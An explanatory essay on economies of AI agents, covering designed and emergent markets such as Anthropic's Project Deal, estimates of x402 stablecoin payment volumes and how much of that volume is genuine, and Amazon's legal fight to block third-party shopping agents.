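# Emergent and deliberately designed economies of AI agents

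## What makes an agent economy emergent or designed?

An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents transact with one another. An AI agent here is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions, such as buying something, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents have begun to pay for services, and some trade among themselves. An agent economy could emerge unplanned from many separate decisions to let agents spend money through existing payment systems. Someone could also design one, with rules in place before the first trade. The difference matters mainly because it may affect how closely the agents' markets connect to other markets, and so how far trouble in one would spread to the other.

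In December 2025, an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. Its principal, an Anthropic employee, had said it could buy itself one gift for under $5. The seller was another Claude agent acting for another employee, and the two closed the deal.

If the agent had gone to an online shop instead, the purchase would have been much like one made by a person. The agent would have paid over a payment rail, a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the US dollar). The shop would have charged its usual price, the usual refund rules would have applied, and nobody at the shop would have needed to know that the buyer was a program.

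The actual sale took place in a market that Anthropic ran for one week and described in *Project Deal* (2026). Only Anthropic employees could take part, and 69 did, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and the answers became the instructions for that employee's agent. The market ran in the workplace chat program Slack, where software gave the agents turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human could step in once trading had begun. Afterwards the employees met to swap the goods, and Anthropic gave each of them a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

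The same balls could sell for the same price in both settings. The settings differ in who decided, before the trade, which agents could take part, how they would deal with each other, and how the result would affect the outside world.

### Two axes and four combinations

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call an agent economy a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional (or designed) if people construct it deliberately, and emergent if it arises simply because many people adopt the technology. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. They treat the two axes as independent, which gives four combinations.

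If enough agents made purchases like the one from the shop, they would form an emergent and permeable economy. Tomašev and colleagues think such an economy will develop unless someone intervenes. They worry because of what has happened in high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. The "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices, is usually blamed on such programs, and a similar crash among agents could spread directly to the human economy.

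Project Deal was an intentional economy, and Anthropic ran four copies of it at the same time but honoured the results of only one. That run was permeable, since its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and real snowboards and books changed owners. In the other three, agents haggled over the same employees' belongings but nothing changed hands, so those runs were also intentional but (nearly) impermeable. The participants did not learn which run was real until the experiment was over. Project Deal shows that the same organiser can make a market open or sealed by deciding what to do with the results. Simulated economies also count as sealed. AgentEconomy, the test environment in *AgentEconomist* (2026), is a closed loop of households, firms, a government and a bank, in which AI models make decisions about work and prices. Economists can use it to try out policies that nobody has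 enacted.

An economy that is both emergent and impermeable is much harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some separation might arise naturally, for instance if people and AI agents have practical difficulty transacting with each other. But people deploy agents to get things, and most of what they want is outside the agent economy, so a market that grows out of those deployments is connected to the wider economy from the start.

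The nearest case is a laboratory experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), which put six identical agents at a time into small worlds lasting 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy", used 3 a day to keep running, and dropped out at zero. The only way to create more was to solve cybersecurity puzzles, of which there were three a day. The agents had tools for sending messages, voting and transferring energy, but no instructions on social or economic strategy. Across the twelve worlds of the main experiment they made 86 transfers, about 18 of which were loans. In worlds where an elected agent handed out the work, a few agents traded votes for access to it. There were no transfers in two of the twelve worlds, or in a further world that had no paid work, although the agents there talked and held elections. The experiment shows that unscripted dealings can emerge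 among agents, but they did so inside a closed world whose rules and accounting the researchers had built.

In practice, then, the four combinations are far from equally populated. Outside the laboratory the sealed half of the scheme is close to empty.

### What the word "sandbox" adds

Tomašev and colleagues concede that an emergent, fully permeable economy would in practice amount to AI agents buying and selling in the existing human economy, rather than forming a separate one. They also acknowledge that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents' trade has value only if they eventually deal with people and ordinary businesses. Sealed experiments are still useful for the information they produce. Every agent economy worth arguing about therefore lies somewhere between the two ends of the permeability axis.

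They say they keep the word because it lets them contrast the default path with the alternatives and draws attention to permeability as something people can vary, even if no single actor controls it. That seems fair, because someone who described the same events as software making purchases would have little reason to ask how much a crash among agents should affect a pension fund.

Tomašev and colleagues formally define a sandbox economy as any set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact. The definition doesn't require a boundary, but in ordinary use a sandbox is a walled-off place where mistakes do no harm. They say openly that they chose the name to reflect their aim that agents should operate safely. A reader who forgets this could believe that a wall already exists and only needs to be maintained.

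A sandbox economy, which is a kind of market, is also easily confused with a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator lets firms test a product with real customers under supervision and relaxed rules. Tomašev and colleagues recommend regulatory sandboxes as well, for piloting agent economies on limited jobs such as running a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. But a shopping agent on trial in a regulatory sandbox might spend real money in any shop in the country, which would make its trade fully permeable. An office market like Anthropic's can run without any such scheme.

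### Designed parts, undesigned whole

On the origin axis, "emergent" can only mean that nobody designed the economy as a whole. No agent economy is free of design, because engineers and lawyers designed the payment rails, the protocols agents use to find tools and talk to each other, and the terms of service of the platforms where agents shop.

The economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar distinction in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982; first volume 1973), between "made" orders (Greek *taxis*) and "grown" ones (*kosmos*). Someone creates a made order by putting its elements in place, as a general arranges an army before battle. It can be no more complex than its maker can survey, and it serves, or once served, its maker's purpose. A grown order results from the actions of many people who did not intend it. Hayek compares it to a crystal, which no one can build by placing individual atoms,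 although a chemist can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. The chemist gets a far more intricate structure but cannot control where a particular atom goes.

On Hayek's account, an agent economy with deliberately designed rules can still be a *kosmos* (a spontaneous order) rather than a *taxis* (an organisation). He separates the origin of an order from the origin of its rules. He allows that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on deliberately made rules, because what happens under them depends on facts the rule-maker did not and could not know. In a shorter essay, *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), he adds that enforcing some of the rules does not turn such an order into an organisation.

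Project Deal fits this description fairly well. Anthropic wrote the market's rules but was still surprised when an agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Calling an agent economy "designed" must therefore mean that somebody set its rules before trade began, namely the entry conditions, the terms of trade and the links to the outside. If somebody also decided who would sell what to whom, the result would be an organisation in Hayek's sense, closer to a firm staffed by software than to a market.

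Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist who has spent much of his career repairing markets, distinguishes a marketplace from the market it serves in *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design* (2018). A marketplace is the infrastructure, rules and customs through which people exchange information and transact, and the market it serves is often much larger. On *Econ To Go*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's podcast, he compares markets to languages, which their users make collectively, whereas one company may build a marketplace, as Uber did.

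One of his examples is the American job market for new economists. Before the early 1970s, many university departments did not formally advertise posts. The American Economic Association began publishing vacancies around 1974. In 2006 it added a way for candidates to signal special interest in up to two employers, and it also runs a website for people still unmatched at the end of the season. Nobody designed the market as a whole, although people designed each of these parts. An emergent agent economy would probably also be made up of designed parts.

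Whether a market is emergent or designed can also depend on when one looks at it. Roth's *Market design and maintenance* gives the history of the market for new American doctors, which began around 1900 with no central organisation. Hospitals competing for good students made offers earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they were hiring two years before graduation. Medical schools then agreed to hold back information about students until fixed dates, and hospitals responded by demanding immediate answers to their offers. A central clearinghouse solved that problem in the early 1950s. By the 1990s more doctors were looking for two jobs as a married couple, which the old procedure handled badly, and Roth directed a redesign. Since then, online applications have become so easy to send that hospitals struggle to evaluate them all, and several medical specialties are trying out signals like those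 used by economists.

Designed economies inherit parts that their designers never chose. Roth observes that theorists often model a marketplace as though it were the participants' whole universe, while real participants can trade before it, after it or elsewhere. *Market Design As Applied Hayekian Insight*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, quotes Hayek's similar point that a person can design only "within a system of rules, which he had not invented". Anthropic's market, Project Deal, ran on Slack, used dollars and took place among colleagues. Although no rule required it, one participant asked for an agent that would not haggle, because he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice.

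*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent agents do not form a society if they deal with each other across the open internet through ad hoc channels, with no common protocol, norms or means of settling disputes. In its account, a platform could make them into a society by imposing rules. On that view, an agent economy without a rule-maker is hardly an economy. But most agents that pay for things do so under some shared rules. When an agent pays by card, for example, the card network's dispute procedure applies, and contract law still binds the people and firms involved. The shared rules in that case come from several parties who never agreed on a plan.

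### Placing a case

Because origin is a matter of degree, asking who holds particular powers is more informative than asking for a label. Three questions do most of the work:

- Who sets entry, that is, who decides which agents may take part?
- Who sets the rules of trade, including what makes a deal binding?
- Who controls the exits, the points where money, goods and obligations pass between the agents' market and the outside?

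All three have counterparts in a longer checklist for comparing economic institutions, proposed in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026). The paper also gives a reason to ask about powers instead of just watching the agents. In its simulation, sixteen route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies worked through 64 prepaid tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier. Under the second, it was extra capacity that the original owner licensed out, and under the third, it was a successor that shared the original's duties. The routes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but who owned the copy, who owed the work and who got paid differed. An observer with only the technical record could not have told the three economies apart.

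When an agent buys ping-pong balls from an online shop, the AI company, the principal's bank and the shop can each refuse the agent. The shop and the card network together set the terms, and nobody controls an exit because the money never left the ordinary economy. When an agent bought ping-pong balls in Project Deal, Anthropic controlled which agents could take part, the terms of trade and the exit to the ordinary economy.

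Many real cases will be mixed. In a walled garden, the market's owner decides which agents may enter and with whom they may deal. The owner holds the first two powers but may still settle every sale in dollars that anyone can take elsewhere, which makes the market both designed and quite permeable. The answers also depend on how much one counts as a single economy, which is why Gurney and Morstatter insist on declaring a scope before placing anything on their chart. If ten companies each designed every rule of their own walled garden, the economy made up of all ten would still have no designer.

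## How much agent trade has already grown up on existing payment rails?

Software has made well over 100 million payments since mid-2025 through x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins over public blockchains. Most were for less than ten cents. Several groups have counted the payments in the public records and tried to estimate how many came from AI agents buying something. Their estimates differ enormously, and the groups that checked who was paying whom got the lowest ones.

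### How an agent pays through x402

Suppose an agent is writing a market report and needs a current price from a data service that charges two cents a query. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the exchange, which runs as follows:

1. The agent requests the price from the service's server, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server replies with the status code "402 Payment Required", the amount, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
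3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move two cents to that address, usually in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a third party that deals with the blockchain for both sides, checks the authorisation, submits it and pays the network's processing fee (called gas).
5. The server sends the data.

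With x402, which the crypto company Coinbase built in May 2025, an AI agent can make a purchase without an account or human approval. The protocol uses the HTTP status code 402. Web engineers set this code aside in 1997 for a time when people would routinely pay for online content, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, but it went unused until x402.

The blockchain settles the payment in step 4, but it can't guarantee the delivery in step 5. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 377 problem reports from 75 software projects that combine agents with blockchains, and nine concerned payment. One project kept finished work available after settlement had failed. Another did the paid work after checking only the signature, and in a third case a server rejected a valid payment.

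Card payments don't work for a two-cent purchase because part of the fee is fixed. Jin and colleagues give the standard US online rate of Stripe, a payment processor, as 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee is $3.20 on a $100 order and just over 30 cents on a two-cent purchase, or fifteen times the price. It exceeds the payment on anything under about 31 cents. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites a finding that 76% of agent payments fall below 30 cents.

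Gas costs much less. Ling and colleagues' two estimates of total gas fees work out to roughly a tenth and a quarter of a cent per payment on Base, the Coinbase-built blockchain that carries much of the x402 traffic. Even that is noticeable on payments this small. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by the blockchain data company Bitquery, puts gas at about a fifth of the median payment on Base in August.

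The fixed fee rules out a separate card payment for every query, but a developer can still buy $20 of credit by card and let an agent draw it down. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, works in a similar way. An agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each (Armani, 2026, *Dune Digest 051*). So x402 has its clearest advantage when an agent makes a single small purchase from a seller it has never dealt with before.

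### Paying by card under a mandate

For purchases the size of ordinary shopping, the fixed fee hardly matters, but a shop or bank that receives an order from a program wants some proof that a person authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through a mandate, a statement the user signs to limit what the agent may buy. A mandate might allow one pair of running shoes for under $120, in which case an order for two pairs would not be authorised. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes the hoped-for result, in which a user sets a budget and a list of approved sellers once, and the agent then makes thousands of payments within those limits.

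The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, keeps the person more involved in the purchase. *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, describes it as a connection between AI assistants and merchants that lets users complete a purchase within a conversation.

In late 2026 these protocols were available, but some fairly basic controls were still new. Amazon's cloud division had added budget and time limits to agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). The card and stablecoin routes are merging. MPP accepts either, and Visa reports that several card-based protocols are adding stablecoins. If an agent buys the wrong thing, Visa can't yet say whether the user, the platform that ran the agent, the developer of the model or the merchant is liable.

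How much people buy this way is hard to establish because card purchases leave no public record, so outsiders can't count agents' card payments as they count x402 payments. The large numbers in circulation are forecasts. CryptoSlate cites McKinsey's estimate that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue by 2030, but that is little help in estimating purchases in 2026.

Coinbase also runs a merchant checkout on Base, and Bitquery found that a single payment processor using it collected about $5.8 million in August for fewer than 75 merchants, averaging about $35 a payment. That is about nine times the value of all the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues found on Base in a month. The record doesn't show whether people or agents placed the orders, but payments of an ordinary shopping size can clearly be worth more in total than millions of tiny ones.

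### What the counts include

Jin and colleagues collected their payment data on 3 August 2026 and looked back 30 days. They started from 105 Base addresses belonging to 21 known facilitators and read the payment instructions in the transactions that these handled. They kept a payment only if the blockchain also showed a USDC transfer with the same payer, recipient and amount. This gave 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. (A "buyer" or "seller" here is a blockchain address, and one firm can control thousands of addresses.)

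Other totals are much larger. Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) in *Fortune*. Hodge found 198.9 million on three blockchains, and Bitquery put the total for August alone at $2.59 billion.

| Source | Chains and period | Payments | Value |
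|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
| Chainalysis, reported by Grigera Naón | Base, mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
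| Visa, excluding identified sham and test payments | mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | five chains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Ling and colleagues' separate, rougher count for the Solana blockchain adds 49.5 million payments worth $9 million. This brings their total to 186 million payments worth $53 million, which is close to Hodge's, given that the two used different dates and Hodge included a third chain.

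Totals over long periods also hide a collapse in the number of payments. Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million payments on Base in November 2025 and 43 million in December, but only 25.3 million from January to late June 2026. Payments had therefore recovered in the month Jin and colleagues measured, but to less than a fifth of the November level.

Chainalysis must be using a narrower definition than the others. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments by June. Adding the month of payments that Jin and colleagues counted and the 9.7 million that Bitquery counted on Base in August already brings the total to around 158 million, 20 million more than Chainalysis reported for a later date.

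Dollar totals depend even more on definitions. The signed authorisation that x402 relies on predates it and is also used by shops, trading venues and services that move money between blockchains. Bitquery counted every payment of this type on five chains and found $2.59 billion, but one contract for moving USDC between chains accounts for 88% of that. Ling and colleagues compare definitions over the same 280 days on Base. Counting every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever relayed a payment of this type gives $42.3 billion. Counting only transfers with the kind of authorisation x402 uses gives $772 million, and also requiring a known x402 facilitator reduces the total to $44.1 million.

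### How many of the payers are agents?

A blockchain records that one address paid another, but not whether an AI model, a scheduled script or a person initiated the payment. One approach is to classify payments by the protocol they use. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the data company's documentation for its x402 and MPP records, classes these payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

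Hodge is much more sceptical. He first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. He then applied two tests to the payers. The permissive one accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict one also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Depending on the test, payers who passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole life of x402.

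The test depends heavily on the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent will try different services while a script repeats the same purchase, and he admits that this may miss agents with only one job. A program that checks the same weather service every hour at a fixed price would fail his test even if it were an AI agent, though such an agent arguably makes few buying decisions.

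Ling and colleagues avoided the question of what the payer was and asked whether the money ever left the payer's own circle of addresses. They traced where each group of wallets got its funds and where the recipients sent the proceeds, and sorted the 136.7 million payments on Base accordingly:

- 21% of payments, with 54% of the value, were fictitious. The payer and recipient were the same address, or the money circulated in a closed loop.
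- 64% of payments, with 17% of the value, stayed within a cluster of linked addresses, most often linked because one funder had supplied them all.
- 15% of payments, with 29% of the value, reached someone outside any cluster that the researchers could identify.

Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, 337 wallets sent more than 31 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder. The exercise cost the funder about $6,900.

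People have reasons to inflate payment counts. Public rankings list x402 services by the number of completed payments, promoters of some crypto tokens depend on high volume, and facilitators pay the gas fees. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, traffic began its largest sustained fall. Some of the large fleets of wallets shut down around the same time, so the fee may not be the only cause.

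Ling and colleagues note that payments in the middle group could reflect real work, since a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account. They therefore give a range for independent trade. The upper bound is $20.3 million, which includes every payment they could not prove fictitious. The lower bound is $187,861, which includes only payments that demonstrably went from outside a seller's cluster to a service they could name. The lower bound may miss some independent trade because they could name only services listed in Coinbase's catalogue, which excludes private ones.

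Neither method is conclusive, but both show that the headline counts don't measure agent trade. The same problem affects the more recent figures. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had bought from a single address about three times a second since mid-July, making 13.2 million payments in 52 days. At that pace, it would have made nearly 5 million payments during the month that Jin and colleagues studied. If their count included payments through the wallet's facilitator, this one pair of addresses accounts for about 40% of their 11.64 million payments.

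That wallet paid at 183,820 different prices, which looks like metered use of a real service. On the Polygon blockchain, by contrast, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Bitquery calculates that these two flows made up 83% of the agent-sized payments it found in August, and that excluding them leaves about 2.2 million a month.

### Registered agents

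One could also count the agents. Since January 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 has let anyone register an agent on a blockchain. Registration gives the agent a permanent identifier and can link to a file that describes its services and how to reach it. A second registry holds client reviews, which an agent can check before paying an unfamiliar agent. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026, 62% of them on BNB Smart Chain.

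Few of these seem to be working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. Only about 12,000 had a valid file that declared at least one service (3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, more than half had no file. On BNB Smart Chain, 85% of the agents with a usable description had one of two stock descriptions of trading agents. The number of registrations is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 51,000 on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues, using a public registry interface, counted 41,000 there in August.

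The reviews have worse problems. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never sent a USDC payment of the type x402 uses, so they can't have used x402 to pay for the service they reviewed. Filing a review there costs about a quarter of a cent in gas, and one top mark would lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers got their first funds. They flagged 91% of the reviewers on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups, and removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents with no reviews.

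Xiong and colleagues used registrations to link some payments on Base to declared agents, counting a payment only if exactly one agent had claimed the receiving wallet. Among agents that had received any such payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These figures leave out payments to shared wallets and payments held in escrow, so actual earnings may be higher.

### What agents buy, and from whom

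Agents' most common purchase is the use of another AI model, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's summary of Chainalysis's report. The summary also reports that US wallets make 88% of the payments for models. Grigera Naón gives the example of an agent stuck on a task, which may pay a more capable model for help, buy up-to-date information from the web, or pay for a tool that checks code for security flaws.

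Hodge grouped identifiable merchants on Base by value and found a less orderly history. In late 2025, much of the money went into speculation, largely the creation of new meme tokens, and there was a burst of spending at one AI analysis service. During the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. Spending on AI services returned in the middle of the year through a service that routes agents' payments. The two accounts are compatible if model use is common but cheap. Roy reported in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value in an earlier Chainalysis analysis, so a category can have the most payments and still account for little of the value.

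A few buyers make most of the payments. In Ling and colleagues' data, the top 112 wallets made more than half of all payments, and when wallets were grouped by operator, the top three operators did. The number of distinct payers on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026. It fell in both November and December, even though the number of payments peaked in those months.

Most of the 84,314 sellers that Jin and colleagues found did little business. According to Bitquery, about 80,600 Base addresses received a payment in July. About 79,300 of them received fewer than ten, and under 5% of that group received anything in August. Around 1,300 received ten or more in July, and about three quarters of those were still trading a month later. The median seller in August earned $2.50.

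Very little of this trade is between agents that haggle, as Anthropic's agents did over ping-pong balls. The usual seller is a web server with a price list. x402 has an option for prices that depend on use, but Ling and colleagues found it on only 259 of some 25,000 listings, most of them from one address that had never settled a payment. Money also flows almost entirely in one direction, from many payers to a hub, and hardly any address that pays another receives a payment back. Among the 40 largest hubs, a typical pair had no payers in common. This pattern suggests software paying for access to an interface. It isn't evidence of fraud, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, an honest billing network would have the same shape.

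The timing of payments supports the same conclusion. Payers of the advertised services that belonged to no identified operator were much more active at some hours of the day than at others, while the wallets in the fictitious group paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. This suggests that the genuine customers are programs that work when their human principals do.

Some existing systems come closer to agent-to-agent trade. Xiong and colleagues describe an escrow system on Base in which a client posts a job and pays a deposit, a provider does the work, and an evaluator may check it before the contract releases the money. The deposit carries no job number and goes to an address that all jobs share, so the payment record alone can't show how much one agent has earned from another. The wallets of registered agents also reveal little about this trade. Jin and colleagues examined 87,359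 transactions from wallets linked to agents that offer tools to other programs, and nearly all the transactions they could identify were token transfers, permissions to spend tokens, and trades on crypto exchanges.

### An economy or a means of payment?

x402 works technically. A program can find a price, pay two cents and get an answer within seconds, which was impractical by card. Some people have also come to rely on it. According to Chainalysis figures in Grigera Naón, the median new wallet in late 2025 held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 18 minutes, and about 90% of the active wallets tracked received more money within 30 days. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects exponential growth as more sellers attract more buyers. However, automated test wallets could produce the same pattern of quick spending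 and regular refills, and Hodge found that the number of apparent agents rose in the spring of 2026 and then fell back.

The sums are still tiny. Hodge estimates that the agents he could identify spent between $5,000 and $11,000 a month. Project Deal, a market inside one company, turned over about $4,000 in a week.

The main objection to calling this trade an agent economy is that such an economy consists of linked markets, and the links are mostly missing. Few sellers share customers, few agents both buy and sell, and there is little sign that prices respond to anything. The trade's small size is a weaker objection, since a small economy is still an economy. So far, a means of payment and a small market for metered online services have emerged. Most of these services are inputs to work that people have asked for.

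That judgement covers only the trade that outsiders can see. Agents may be buying far more with cards or through prepaid accounts with AI companies, but most of those purchases would be ordinary shopping and software bills with a program placing the order. On public blockchains, the clearest sign of change would be addresses that earn money from some agents and spend it with others, because a price rise or failure at one seller could then spread to the rest.

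## Would an economy that grows this way be open to the human economy by default?

Tomašev and colleagues start from the assumption that an unplanned agent economy would probably be permeable, meaning that events inside it would affect the human economy and vice versa. They don't set out the argument step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Agents spend money that people also use, such as dollars on a card or dollar stablecoins.
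2. They buy things that people also want.
3. They act for human principals, who supply the money and withdraw the gains.
4. They trade on platforms that companies built for people, such as online shops.
5. So a price rise, a failure or a windfall among agents changes what some people pay or earn, and events in the human economy reach agents by the same routes.

No one has to decide to open the boundary between the agent and human economies. Someone who sends an agent to buy a phone charger connects the two without meaning to. Keeping them apart would take a deliberate decision by more than one firm. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Reducing it is therefore a collective action problem. Everyone might be safer if agents' markets were better insulated, but a firm that insulated only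 its own agents would lose sales and gain little protection.

### Following a dollar through two agents

Suppose an importer needs to know the tariff on a medical device. She moves a dollar from her bank account into a stablecoin and lets her agent spend it. The agent pays it to a second agent, which resells a specialist's tariff service. *SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) proposes terms for this kind of sale. The market destroys 1% of each payment, so that anyone who fakes business by trading with themselves loses money. The specialist then gets 85% of the reseller's fee, and the reseller keeps 15%.

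On those terms, about 84 cents go to the person who maintains the tariff service and about 15 cents to the reseller's owner. The maintainer pays an AI company for the use of its model, exchanges the rest for ordinary dollars and spends them on groceries.

Maintainers also bear losses. In Zhao's design, they put up a deposit, and a service found to have caused an error forfeits 8 to 25 times its fee for that step. Changes outside the market affect it too. If a European regulator changes a tariff overnight, an agent using the old figure will produce an invoice that the customer rejects. Maintainers can update their services' rules in plain English. In Zhao's tests with live AI models, the market of specialist services completed 98.3% of the tasks, while a single model without the specialists' private rules completed none.

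The money may take longer to return to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two users whose agents are trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One agent accepts payment from the other to compromise on some of its user's wishes, and later spends the money on something its user cares about more. Money could pass among many agents like this before anyone withdrew it. But the deal affects a person before any money leaves the agents' market, because the user whose agent compromised gets a different holiday.

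These channels exist, but that does not mean much passes through them. An economy that is open by default may at first be too small for its openness to matter. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends partly on how much of all economic activity goes through agents' markets. Hodge could attribute a few thousand dollars a month to agents using x402, and if trade of that size stopped, hardly anyone outside it would notice.

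### Shops that turn agents away

Tomašev and colleagues think practical difficulties might separate the two economies without anyone planning it. In 2026, the most visible of these difficulties was that some large shops refused to serve other companies' agents.

An agent built into a web browser uses the same links and buttons as a person. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that a site therefore doesn't have to provide anything special for agents, and that a user can bring one even if the site doesn't want it, as was the case with Amazon.

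The agent was the optional assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release. Perplexity declined to add a label (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, and Amazon sued in early November.

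The suit relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged Comet worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, where Amazon couldn't tell it apart from a person.

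On 9 March 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant out of those accounts while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the principle behind her ruling is that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the user allows that access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

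On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical facts they relied on. Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any browser. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the help of the assistant, which is a tool, not a person. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

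This supports the argument for permeability by default. Under the anti-hacking laws, a visit by Comet's assistant counts as a visit by its user. The court treated the agent as part of how a person shops, so nobody had to write a new rule to admit it to a market built for people.

The ruling is narrow, however. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges confined it to "access" under the CFAA and to the facts before them. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Claims for breach of such terms can succeed. Ropes & Gray gives the example of LinkedIn, which could not use the CFAA to stop the company hiQ from copying public data off its site. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

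Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves. He sees no easy answer. People can't reasonably check the terms of every site before they visit it, but Amazon had made its refusal clear, so it is fair to ask why the law shouldn't enforce it.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected its latest attempt to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By late September the injunction was gone, but the lawsuit continued and the contract question was still open.

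The evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. A pop-up told Muse's users that unauthorised agents violated conditions the users had agreed to. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details.

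Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* reports that eBay banned outside shopping agents from 20 February 2026 while developing one of its own.

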